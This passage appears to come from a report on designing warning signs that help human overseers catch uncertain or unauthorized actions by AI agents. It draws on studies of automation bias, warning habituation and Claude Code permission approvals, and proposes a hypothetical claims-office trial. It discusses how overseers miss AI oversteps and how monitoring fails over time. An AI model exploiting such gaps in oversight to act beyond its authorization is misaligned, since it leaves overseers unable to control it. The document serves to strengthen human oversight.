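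But the display group reported working harder and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather when the heart was beating slowly. In the 80 seconds before the takeover, they spent about 12% of the time looking at the display, and participants disliked having to keep checking it. By contrast, drivers with an earlier seven-bar display, which Kunze and colleagues describe, looked away from the road for longer than drivers without it, but still took over faster. A sign that appears only when the detector's score crosses the threshold should need less checking than a heart that beats continuously.

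The car failed only once, in the thickest fog, when the heart on the display was at its fastest. It never failed with the heart at 50. The results therefore show how drivers respond to a true warning, but not what happens when the car fails while the display looks calm, a gap that matters for AI signs.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, put the display on the outside of the car. Twenty-six people in virtual reality crossed a street at night in front of a driverless car that projected a green zebra crossing when it gave way. In some trials, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, the car braked unevenly, more so when its confidence was low. People found the percentages easier to notice and understand than the uneven braking, and preferred them. High confidence made people feel better about the car.

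But the car stopped every time, so anyone who trusted it was right to do so. The study therefore does not show whether a 20% reading would keep someone on the pavement when the car was not going to stop, which is the decision a warning is meant to change.

### Highlighted words and code

A highlight marks only the doubtful part of an output, so the reader knows where to look, but it is hard to choose what to mark.

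*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of highlighting AI-suggested code in a study with 30 programmers. One highlighted the tokens the model had given the lowest probability. The other highlighted the tokens a second model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes. *HiLDe* (2025), which describes another tool for programmers, reports that earlier research found no advantage in highlighting the model's uncertainty alone. A low-probability token may be just one of several equally good choices, so highlighting it can draw the programmer's attention to correct code.

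Better targeting does not guarantee a benefit either. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied professional translators who correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 translators worked on the same texts in one of four versions:

- no highlights
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty
- highlights from a separate model trained to find errors
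- highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed

The last version is close to a perfect detector, but no version made translators consistently faster. Differences between individual translators mattered more than the highlights. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights were up to twice as slow on biomedical texts as they were without them, and two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Translators also took longer when more of the text was highlighted.

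These results seem to conflict with the puzzle experiment, where perfectly placed hedges helped a great deal. The results probably differ because translators read every word anyway, while the Helper could not see the board and had only the message. A sign should help most where the overseer would not otherwise look. In the claims office, the sign for changed bank details should therefore help more than one for drafts that the overseer already reads in full.

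QE4PE had only three translators per version in each language, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, and translators with each kind of highlight found most of them.

### Clinicians and warnings about the AI

An uncertainty display can look successful in a trial that doesn't measure errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines an AI had drawn on spinal scans, with and without information about its uncertainty. With the information, they rated their trust in the AI at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still catch the bad outlines, which trust scores and review times don't measure.

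No published trial appears to have tested an out-of-distribution flag on clinicians or other professionals. The closest study tested a message that the AI was leaving the decision to the clinician. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment.

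Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, at least one of the AI's predictions was unreliable. One randomly chosen group of clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the unreliable ones with the message "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and included a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect detector.

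| Decisions on the conditions with unreliable predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the needless treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed as many real conditions as when they saw those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions for which a prediction was shown. Before starting, every clinician in this group had to confirm that a deferral might or might not mean the AI suspected the condition, but this evidently did not determine how they used the message.

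The rise in missed conditions was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and only 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people what a deferral means. But the experienced clinicians were older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare these groups properly. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference from that baseline. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two AI groups.

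Suppose the claims office's agent checks a claim for income, residence and disability, and the out-of-distribution sign replaces only the disability result because of the foreign medical form. An overseer might take the missing result to mean that the agent found no disability. The sign should say "Disability not assessed. Decide this part from the original form." No group in the trial saw the unreliable prediction together with a warning, so an office that wants to keep the agent's draft on screen below the sign would have to test that itself.

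### Outputs without a label

When some outputs carry a warning, people may assume the others are safe. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study led by Sandra Höltervennhoff and Jonas Ricker, tested a similar effect with labels for AI-generated images. Its 1,354 participants, from the United States and the European Union, each judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had real images and half had AI-generated ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. A control group saw no labels, while a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, a third of the images were labeled incorrectly, so some real images carried the label and some AI images did not.

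| Post | Accuracy in the groups with labels, compared with no labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Higher |
| True claim, AI image | Lower |
| False claim, real image | Lower |
| True claim, real image | No clear difference |

Participants treated the label as evidence that the claim was false, and its absence as evidence that the claim was true. They became better at rejecting false posts with AI images, but they doubted true posts with AI images and believed more false posts with real photographs. Their overall ability to separate true claims from false ones, measured as d′, fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41. It would have risen if labels had made people more careful about every post. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the institute behind the study, quotes Höltervennhoff's summary of the effect of labels as "more cautious, but not necessarily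 more accurate". People also kept using the labels when a third of the labels were wrong.

The study made the label a poor guide to truth by pairing AI images with true claims as often as with false ones. A warning sign from a decent detector would be a better guide, so it should help people more on the outputs that carry it. People could still do worse on the outputs without a sign.

The puzzle experiment gives mixed evidence on this. Participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge in the Self-hedged version, up from 56% for the same moves in the Described version. In the Hedged version, acceptance of such moves fell from 51% to 37%. Seeing hedges on plainly wrong moves may have made those participants warier of the AI in general. Either change could be partly due to chance.

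Even a small rise would matter. Suppose a detector catches 60% of the wrong drafts, and its sign cuts acceptance of those by 16 points, as in the Self-hedged version. If acceptance of the other 40% rises by 6 points, the overall fall is

0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 points,

instead of 9.6. A quarter of the benefit has gone, and a trial in which every error carried a sign would not have noticed.

### A trial in the claims office

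None of these experiments isolates what a symbol adds to words. The office could test this by comparing three groups of overseers. One group would see the agent's drafts with no warning, another would see the sign's sentences in ordinary type, and the third would see the complete sign, with its colour, shape and symbol. The detector should place the warnings at the threshold the office plans to use, so that the test includes its misses and false alarms. The test should use copies of claims, so that no claimant suffers if an overseer approves a wrong draft.

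Testers should randomize overseers rather than individual claims. If an overseer saw signs on a random half of the flagged claims, those signs could change how they treated the other half, just as the image labels affected unlabelled posts, and comparing the two halves would hide that effect.

The cost of a sign is harder to detect than its benefit. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between two acceptance rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

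n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent decisions. A fall from 57% to 36% in acceptance of wrong drafts takes about 85 wrong drafts per group. A fall from 79% to 74% in acceptance of right drafts takes about 1,100 right ones. A small trial can therefore easily find the benefit and report "no significant loss" of good work when the loss is real. The office should give the plausible range for the loss and put both ends of it into the break-even formula.

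Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the test actually needs more claims, and also more people. With 12 overseers there would be only four per group, and one unusually careful person could decide the result. The office could instead have every overseer use each version for a while, in random order, and compare each person's decisions across versions. But someone who has spent a week with the signs may keep trusting unmarked drafts after the signs are gone. The office can check for this by looking separately at the first period, before anyone has switched.

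## Keeping overseers responsive over months of use

A trial of a few weeks can show that a sign improves decisions while it is new. At 37 warnings a day, the overseer in the claims office would see about 8,000 in a year. People may respond less over that time for at least three reasons.

| | Habituation | Learned distrust | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Seeing the same sign again and again | Learning that most of the warnings are false | Long or demanding work |
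| What weakens | Attention to that sign and to anything that looks like it | Willingness to act on the sign, even after reading it | Responses to everything |
| How the person responds to something unfamiliar | Normally | Normally, until it also proves unreliable | Poorly |
| Remedy | Fewer repeats or a change in appearance | More accurate warnings | Rest or a shorter shift |

Learned distrust is the cry-wolf effect, and a better detector reduces it. Habituation can set in even if every warning is true.

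### Watching habituation in the brain

In many studies, researchers only infer habituation from seeing people ignore warnings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a measure of brain activity, allows a more direct test. In a 2014 study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply as people saw the same pictures again. It fell more for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. The team concluded that people tune out warnings because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless.

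*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) tested a *polymorphic* warning, which changes its appearance. Its abstract, quoted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015), reports that visual activity in the brain dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning. Brain scans and mouse movements both showed that people habituated much less to the changing warning. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) then compared 12 ways of changing a warning. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle and making it zoom in.

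These were single sessions, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, and each warning appeared four times a day. Participants also saw new images every day, so the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

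People's eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Within a day, each repeat of an unchanging warning reduced the number of pauses by about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a changing one. Across the five days, pauses declined only about a fifth more slowly for the changing warnings.

Attention recovered only partly between sessions. Averaged over both kinds of warning, a warning drew about 0.76 fewer pauses on its fourth showing of the day than on its first, and regained about 0.37 by the next day. If an overseer starts each day a little less attentive than the day before, their attention could decline a long way over several months, though a five-day study cannot show where the decline would stop.

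### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

People who look at a warning less because they recognize it might still respond correctly, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment that measured what people did. Every weekday for three weeks, students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps from an app store the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each download listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and they passed a quiz on this rule before they started.

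The researchers randomly assigned each student to a warning that always looked the same or to one that changed every time. They analysed the 102 students who completed at least half of the days. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the group with the unchanging warning refused 55%, and the group with the changing warning refused 76%.

These students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, or about 71 in all. For a typical student with the unchanging warning, the researchers' model gives

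share refused = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.08 − 0.027n))),

where n is the number of warnings seen so far. The share falls from 89% at the start to 54% after 71 warnings. The claims overseer would see 71 warnings in less than two days. The formula probably exaggerates the danger for overseers, because the students were doing an errand for course credit and an overseer is paid to check. But it suggests that an office should start measuring responses in the first week.

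Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some of the decline may have occurred because they learned to distrust the warnings. But this applied equally to both groups, so it does not easily explain the 21-point gap between them.

The "unchanging" warning listed each app's permissions, so its text differed from app to app. Accurate, specific sentences are therefore not enough to keep people reading. Vance and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people saw a message many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

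### Harmless notices that look like warnings

People can habituate to a warning they have never seen if it resembles something they see often, which researchers call *generalization*. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a small box that reported their score. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any of these boxes, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 of the boxes. The table gives the share of each group who clicked through the warning, calculated from the odds in the researchers' model.

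| Warning | Similarity to the score box | Clicked through, first picture | Clicked through, fifteenth picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website wants your location | Very similar | 25% | 46% |
| A website wants to install an add-on | Fairly similar | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | Not similar | 13% | 8% (could be chance) |
| Save a program file | Not similar | 3% | 3% |

To check for fatigue, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People who saw the duck after 14 score boxes reacted no faster than people who saw it at the start, so they were not simply rushing or worn out.

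The experiment is weaker evidence that similarity explains the whole pattern, because the four warnings also required different actions and hardly anyone saved the program file even at the start. The result for the add-on was borderline.

Still, the claims office could easily avoid using the sign's design for anything else. If its software also used amber triangles for unsaved changes and expiring passwords, the overseer could get used to ignoring them, including the "uncertain" sign, before the agent made its first mistake. Software companies usually want all their messages to look alike, so a designer would have to make a deliberate exception for the sign.

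### Browser warnings that people rarely see

Browsers show an SSL warning when they cannot establish that a connection to a website is private. In field data from 2013, Chrome users continued to the website after 70% of these warnings, compared with 33% for Firefox users. Chrome users ignored the most common type of SSL warning more often and faster than any other type. They clicked through 82% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, and took longer to decide. Habituation would produce this pattern, but the most common type may also have been a false alarm more often.

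Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), tried to write a warning that Chrome users would understand. They removed the technical terms and cut the reading level from eleventh grade to about sixth. To test whether people could tell which of their data was at risk, they asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two possible answers. The share who chose correctly rose from 37.7% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing.

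The researchers also changed the design by making the button for going back bright blue and moving the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They tested the text and the design separately on Chrome users.

| Text | Design | Share of warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

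Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. The slightly clearer text had almost no effect by itself, and people obeyed the warning more often without needing to understand it better. The yellow version did worse than the grey one, which is a reason to test whether the AI signs need to be amber.

Chrome adopted the grey version in August 2014, and the share of warnings that ordinary users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. Several months later it was still 61% with the same design. Felt and colleagues note that most users saw at most one SSL warning a month. An unchanging sign can therefore stay effective for months if people rarely see it. By contrast, students who saw nearly five warnings a day became much less careful within three weeks.

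The claims office wants the overseer to check each warning rather than simply obey it. Most of the warnings would be false alarms, so steering the overseer towards stopping every payment would delay many legitimate ones. The bright button should open the record of the bank change, so that checking is the easiest thing to do.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

Coding agents offer the closest real example of an overseer facing repeated warnings about an AI. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. In August, it reported 97%. The company also found that 62% of users had avoided some requests altogether, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

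A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. The rate has to be compared with the share of requests that deserved approval. In the claims office, about 19% of the warnings at the middle threshold would be true, so a perfect overseer would release the other 81%. An overseer who released 97% would stop at most about 16% of the real oversteps. Doing the same calculation for Claude Code would require knowing how many requests its users should have refused.

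The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They were evidently willing to push back when requests were less frequent and gave them more to judge. But people may reject a plan because they want something slightly different, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. Testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could fatigue or a reasonable belief that the next request would be as harmless as the last 50. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. All the testers were working in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk.

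Testers caught very few of the commands even at the start of the session, so habituation during the session was probably not the only problem. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving such requests, and others may not have understood the command. Changing the sign's appearance would do little to help testers who didn't understand the command.

### How a constant sign can still get noticed

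People habituate more slowly to a sign that keeps changing, but a standard is meant to make the sign look the same everywhere. A partial solution is to vary only the features that don't carry meaning. On the AI signs, the symbol, colour, outline and heading carry meaning, so they would stay fixed. This rules out two of the four most effective changes from the imaging research. Turning the background red would make an amber sign look urgent, and adding or changing the symbol could make it look like a different sign.

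Motion is a better candidate. A sign could jiggle one day and zoom in the next, each time settling into its standard form. The students with changing warnings saw 16 versions, half of them animated, but Vance and colleagues did not report how well the animated ones worked alone, so motion might produce much less than the full 21-point advantage. The office would also need a setting to turn the motion off, since it makes some people feel ill.

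Moving the sign around the screen would be riskier, because a fixed position helps people find it and helps colour-blind people identify it. Changing the order of the buttons would avoid this problem, and Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which people ignored risky warnings less often when the buttons moved. But an overseer who has learned where "hold" is could press "release" by mistake, so the software should require confirmation before releasing a payment.

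Showing fewer warnings requires no change to the sign. In another experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. The office could let the overseer approve a hospital's new form once, instead of flagging every claim that arrives on it. Claude Code's automatic mode goes further by having a second AI model block risky actions while the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, so the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This spares the overseer most interruptions, but the second model misses some oversteps.

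Better timing may help too. In slides about this research, Vance reports that people disregard far fewer security messages when they are not busy with something else. An amber sign could wait until the overseer finishes the current claim, but a red one could wait only if the payment is already on hold.

The sign could also require a response, so that the overseer cannot dismiss it with a reflexive click. Extra clicks are probably too easy. In the 2013 browser data, Firefox users had to click three times to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. A response that depends on the case, such as picking the account number on the claimant's original form from a list of four, should be harder to give without thinking. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI oversight. It would add time to every false alarm, so the office should save it for red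 signs.

The best combination for the claims office is probably a fixed sign with varied motion, no look-alike notices and as few repeats as possible. If the red sign appeared only about once a month, its motion might not need to vary.

### Seeded test cases

The office will rarely know how many real oversteps the overseer has missed, because a missed one looks like any other payment until somebody complains. Airports have a similar problem, since a screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. They use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat. The machine then displays a message that the threat was a test image, or that the screener missed one. Supervisors can see how many test images each screener caught.

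Besides measuring performance, the test images make threats less rare, which helps because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The images also provide immediate feedback, which real threats seldom do.

The claims office could copy a closed claim, change the bank details and put the copy in the overseer's queue with the red sign. The software must prevent any payment on the copy. Anthropic took the same precaution in its test by changing only the text the testers saw, so approving a dangerous command never ran it.

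The middle threshold produces 37 warnings a day and the office can check 40, which leaves room for three seeded cases. Those three would raise the share of warnings that need action from 19% to about 25%, so they might also reduce learned distrust. But the overseer would also see the sign more often. If real warnings are rare, an office should seed only a few cases, or it could cause the habituation it wants to measure.

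Seeded cases have to look like real ones. If they all came from claims closed last year, the overseer would soon learn to recognize them by date. Seeded errors in draft decisions should sometimes appear without a sign, to check that the overseer still reads drafts the detector has passed. Staff should know that the office uses test cases, but not which ones they are. They should also know that after a low score, the office will review the sign and the workload before anyone questions their competence. Otherwise they may put their effort into spotting the tests.

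### A maintenance plan

The limits below are proposals for the claims office, not industry norms. The office would set its baselines in the second month, when the sign is no longer new.

| Measure | What the office records | Result that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Median time from the sign's appearance to the overseer's first step, separately for red and amber | 50% longer than the baseline |
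| Dismissed unread | Share of warnings released without opening the bank record or the evidence | Above 10% |
| Release rate | Share of real warnings that end in release | Above 90% |
| Hit rate on seeded cases | Number stopped out of 60 a month | 40 or fewer |

Response time is the hardest of these to interpret. A slower response may mean the sign no longer attracts attention, but a faster one may come from practice or carelessness. The red sign has 29 words, which take about seven seconds to read, and an experienced overseer does not need to read them all every time. "Unread" should therefore mean that the overseer never opened the evidence.

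The limit on the release rate follows from the detector's accuracy. If 19% of warnings are true and the overseer releases more than 90% of all warnings, they are releasing at least about half of the real oversteps the detector flagged.

The hit rate on seeded cases should decide whether to redesign the sign, because it is the only one of the four measures that directly tracks whether the overseer stops known oversteps. The office set the threshold at 40 or fewer stopped in a month, assuming that checks stop 80% of unauthorized actions, or 48 of the 60 seeded cases. If the true rate stays at 80%, the overseer has only about a 1% chance of stopping 40 or fewer. If the true rate has fallen to 60%, that chance is about 88%. With only 20 seeded cases a month, the office would find it much harder to tell a real decline from chance.

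When the hit rate reaches the limit, the office should find out why before it changes anything. It could give a random half of the next month's seeded cases an unfamiliar look, as the researchers did with the duck. With 30 cases of each kind, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 90%.

If the overseer catches many more of the warnings with an unfamiliar look, the problem is habituation. The office should then remove look-alike notices and repeated warnings, and vary the warnings' motion. If the new look makes no difference, the office should compare hit rates early and late in the shift to check for fatigue, and ask the overseer how often the warnings turn out to be true. A new symbol should be the last resort, because every overseer would have to learn it, the office would have to repeat the comprehension tests, and people would eventually habituate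 to it too.

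## Turning a tested sign into a common standard

A sign that works in one claims office becomes a standard only when other companies use it too. The drawing needs an owner, somebody has to define when the sign should appear, and companies need a reason to adopt it. At present, different bodies are responsible for these tasks.

| Body | What it covers | What it could settle for an AI sign |
|---|---|---|
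| ISO/TC 145 | Graphical symbols | The drawing, its referent and the evidence that people understand it |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | AI | Definitions of the three states and tests for detectors |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European AI standards, including those that support the EU AI Act | How the sign helps a company meet a legal duty |
| Aviation regulators, such as the FAA and EASA | Aircraft and their alerts | Colour, urgency and response on the flight deck |
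| IEC and ISO medical committees | Alarms on medical equipment | The same for hospitals |
| ISO/TC 22 and the UN vehicle forum | Dashboard symbols and vehicle rules | The same for drivers |

ISO/TC 145 has separate subcommittees for safety signs and for symbols on equipment. The safety signs in ISO 7010 are for preventing accidents, fighting fires, warning of health hazards and evacuating buildings. An AI sign in an operating theatre might qualify, but one about a misdirected payment probably would not. A sign that every kind of overseer could use is more likely to belong in the database of equipment symbols.

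### From a request form to a vote

A new ISO symbol goes through roughly these steps.

1. A national standards body or another eligible organization fills in a request form with the drawing, the referent, the intended use and any comprehension results.
2. The committee's experts check the drawing against the design rules and look for existing symbols with a similar meaning. They may ask for changes or more testing.
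3. The committee decides whether to start a project. For an entirely new standard, two-thirds of the members who vote must agree, and at least four or five must promise to work on it.
4. A working group prepares a draft, and the committee's members comment on it.
5. ISO's national members vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's own voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
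6. If the draft then needs technical changes, members vote again, for eight weeks, under the same rule.
7. ISO publishes the result and reviews it at least every five years.

If 40 countries vote, 11 can block the sign. A sign that does well in Europe but badly in Asia could therefore be rejected, which is a practical reason to test it abroad before anyone fills in the form.

ISO is revising its comprehension test, ISO 9186-1:2014, which it last confirmed in 2019 and now lists as "to be revised". A working group of ISO/TC 145 began the revision on 3 June 2025. The next planned document is a committee draft, the version members comment on in step 4. The 2014 method remains current until the new edition appears. An office that tests a sign now should keep every participant's original answers so that it can mark them again if the scoring changes. If the questions change, it will need new participants.

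### What Article 14 and EASA require

A legal duty would give companies a stronger reason to adopt a sign than an ISO number. The closest one is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
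- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not require a visual sign, and the only specific control it mentions is a stop button. A red octagon could help an overseer notice an anomaly, but so could a sound or a plain-text message.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so Article 14 would cover a European version of the claims office. Article 14 does not apply yet. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports that a provisional political agreement of 7 May 2026 moved the start date for these uses to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. In the November opinion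 article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) also gives December 2027 as the date for most companies and complains that nobody has told them how to comply.

JTC 21 could fill that gap, because the European Commission has asked it and its parent organizations for standards on human oversight. When the Commission formally lists such a standard, authorities presume that companies following it meet the matching part of the Act. If the standard included a set of warning signs, even as one option among several, many companies would probably use them to avoid justifying their own.

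The Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles mostly to their own safety laws. In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning is more specific than Article 14. EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have shown that the system works, and to indicate any deviation to the user, which amounts to an out-of-distribution warning. It also asks for similar monitoring of outputs and for training in how to respond. But the guidance is not law, and applicants decide what the warning looks like. EASA began turning its guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025.

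### The EU icons for AI-generated content

The nearest precedent for a common AI sign is the European Union's set of icons for AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. The icons are part of a voluntary code on how to make these disclosures. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

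The first draft, in December 2025, proposed a common icon. Until the icon was ready, companies could use a two-letter abbreviation such as AI, KI or IA, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code of Practice on AI Labelling and Transparency* (2026). The draft also separated "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025), said it was unclear how widely the icon would be adopted.

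The second draft, published in March, dropped the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The draft included sample icons for discussion and proposed a task force to help develop and possibly test a final icon.

The final code came out on 10 June 2026 with three icons and restored a similar distinction. One reads "AI GENERATED" and another "AI MODIFIED". The third has only the letters "AI", for companies that want to add their own text or a link to more detail. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives the example of a real photograph of an empty apartment to which AI has added furniture, which would carry the "AI MODIFIED" icon.

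Companies do not have to use the icons, and using them does not prove compliance with the law. But companies that sign the code can rely on its measures to show compliance, while others have to show that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. An AI warning sign tied to Article 14 could spread in the same way.

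### The missing test report

The annex to the European Commission's final code (2026) describes user tests in several EU countries. The testers measured whether people noticed, recognized and understood the icons, and how the icons affected trust and perceptions of authenticity. People noticed all the designs, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. This fits Wiedenbeck's earlier finding about icons with text labels.

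The annex says the findings and method will be made public, but as of December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published them. The annex does not give the number of participants, the countries, the questions or the scores for each design. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the three icons would pass the 67% or 85% mark, or how many people misread "AI GENERATED" as "false". The main finding also varies between documents. The annex names two measures on which text helped, while the European Commission's web page says performance improved "across all measures".

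The Commission has published comparable work before. London Economics' *Design and behavioural research study to create an EU harmonised label* (2025) announced the final report of an experiment on product guarantee labels, which measured whether consumers understood the designs and made better-informed purchases. Academic researchers have also published tests of AI labels. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or to a control group. Labels made people more likely to believe that content came from AI, but how much they trusted the label depended on its design.

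The committee should see the full test results before it votes on an AI warning sign. A summary saying that a design "performed well" could leave out a 6% rate of critical confusion, which would be enough to fail the American standard.

The code states that the disclosure is about the content's artificial origin and is not meant to tell people whether to trust it. An AI-written article no longer needs an origin label if an editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it, whereas a warning sign appears because a person still needs to look.

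### The same label with unequal detectors

Social media platforms show what can happen when companies share a type of label but not a detector. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten popular AI tools to generate images and videos of a person walking down the street. They uploaded all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube. A day later, they checked whether each platform had added an AI label.

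| Platform | Files labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals that they came from AI, so most of the missed files were not especially hard cases. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few files. The researchers uploaded no real photographs, so the experiment does not measure false alarms.

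A missing label is weaker evidence that a post is real on platforms that detect fewer AI-generated posts. If a fifth of the posts on each platform were AI-generated and no platform labelled a real post by mistake, then at these hit rates about 4% of unlabelled posts on Instagram would be AI-generated, compared with 13% on X. Someone who learned to trust unlabelled posts on Instagram would be wrong about three times as often on X.

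The platforms also differed in the wording and position of their labels. Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, where people have to click to see them. Most platforms removed many of the machine-readable signals from files they processed, so the next platform to receive a file would have less to detect.

A warning sign would have the same problem, plus false alarms. Suppose two suppliers use the same red octagon on agents that each take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them unauthorized.

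| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Warnings per day | 19 | 206 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 47% | 3% |
| Unauthorized actions without a warning | 1 | 4 |

An overseer who watches both agents would see the octagon 225 times a day, and 15 of those warnings, or about 7%, would be correct. If the overseer judges the octagon by that overall record, supplier B's false alarms will lead them to ignore supplier A's good warnings. Different signs would at least let the overseer learn which supplier to believe.

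The detectors may also detect different things. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, points out that EU law leaves room for argument about when a filter, an automatic subtitle or a retouched background makes content "AI-modified". Sekwenz also cites a study of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok, in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a label although their information was benign, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had no label. In the claims office, one supplier might count a corrected spelling in a claimant's address as an unauthorized change and another might not.

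### One universal set or one for each sector

The main argument for a universal set of signs is that people could carry what they learn from one system to the next. An overseer who works with four AI products, each with its own three signs, has to learn 12 signs instead of the three in a universal set. A universal set would help temporary staff and people who change jobs the most. It would also let companies share the cost of testing.

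The main argument against a common standard is that the same state calls for different actions in different jobs. The table illustrates this with plausible responses to an input unlike those used in testing.

| Overseer | First response | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Claims officer | Decide the claim by hand | Days |
| Radiologist | Read the scan without the AI's suggestion | Minutes |
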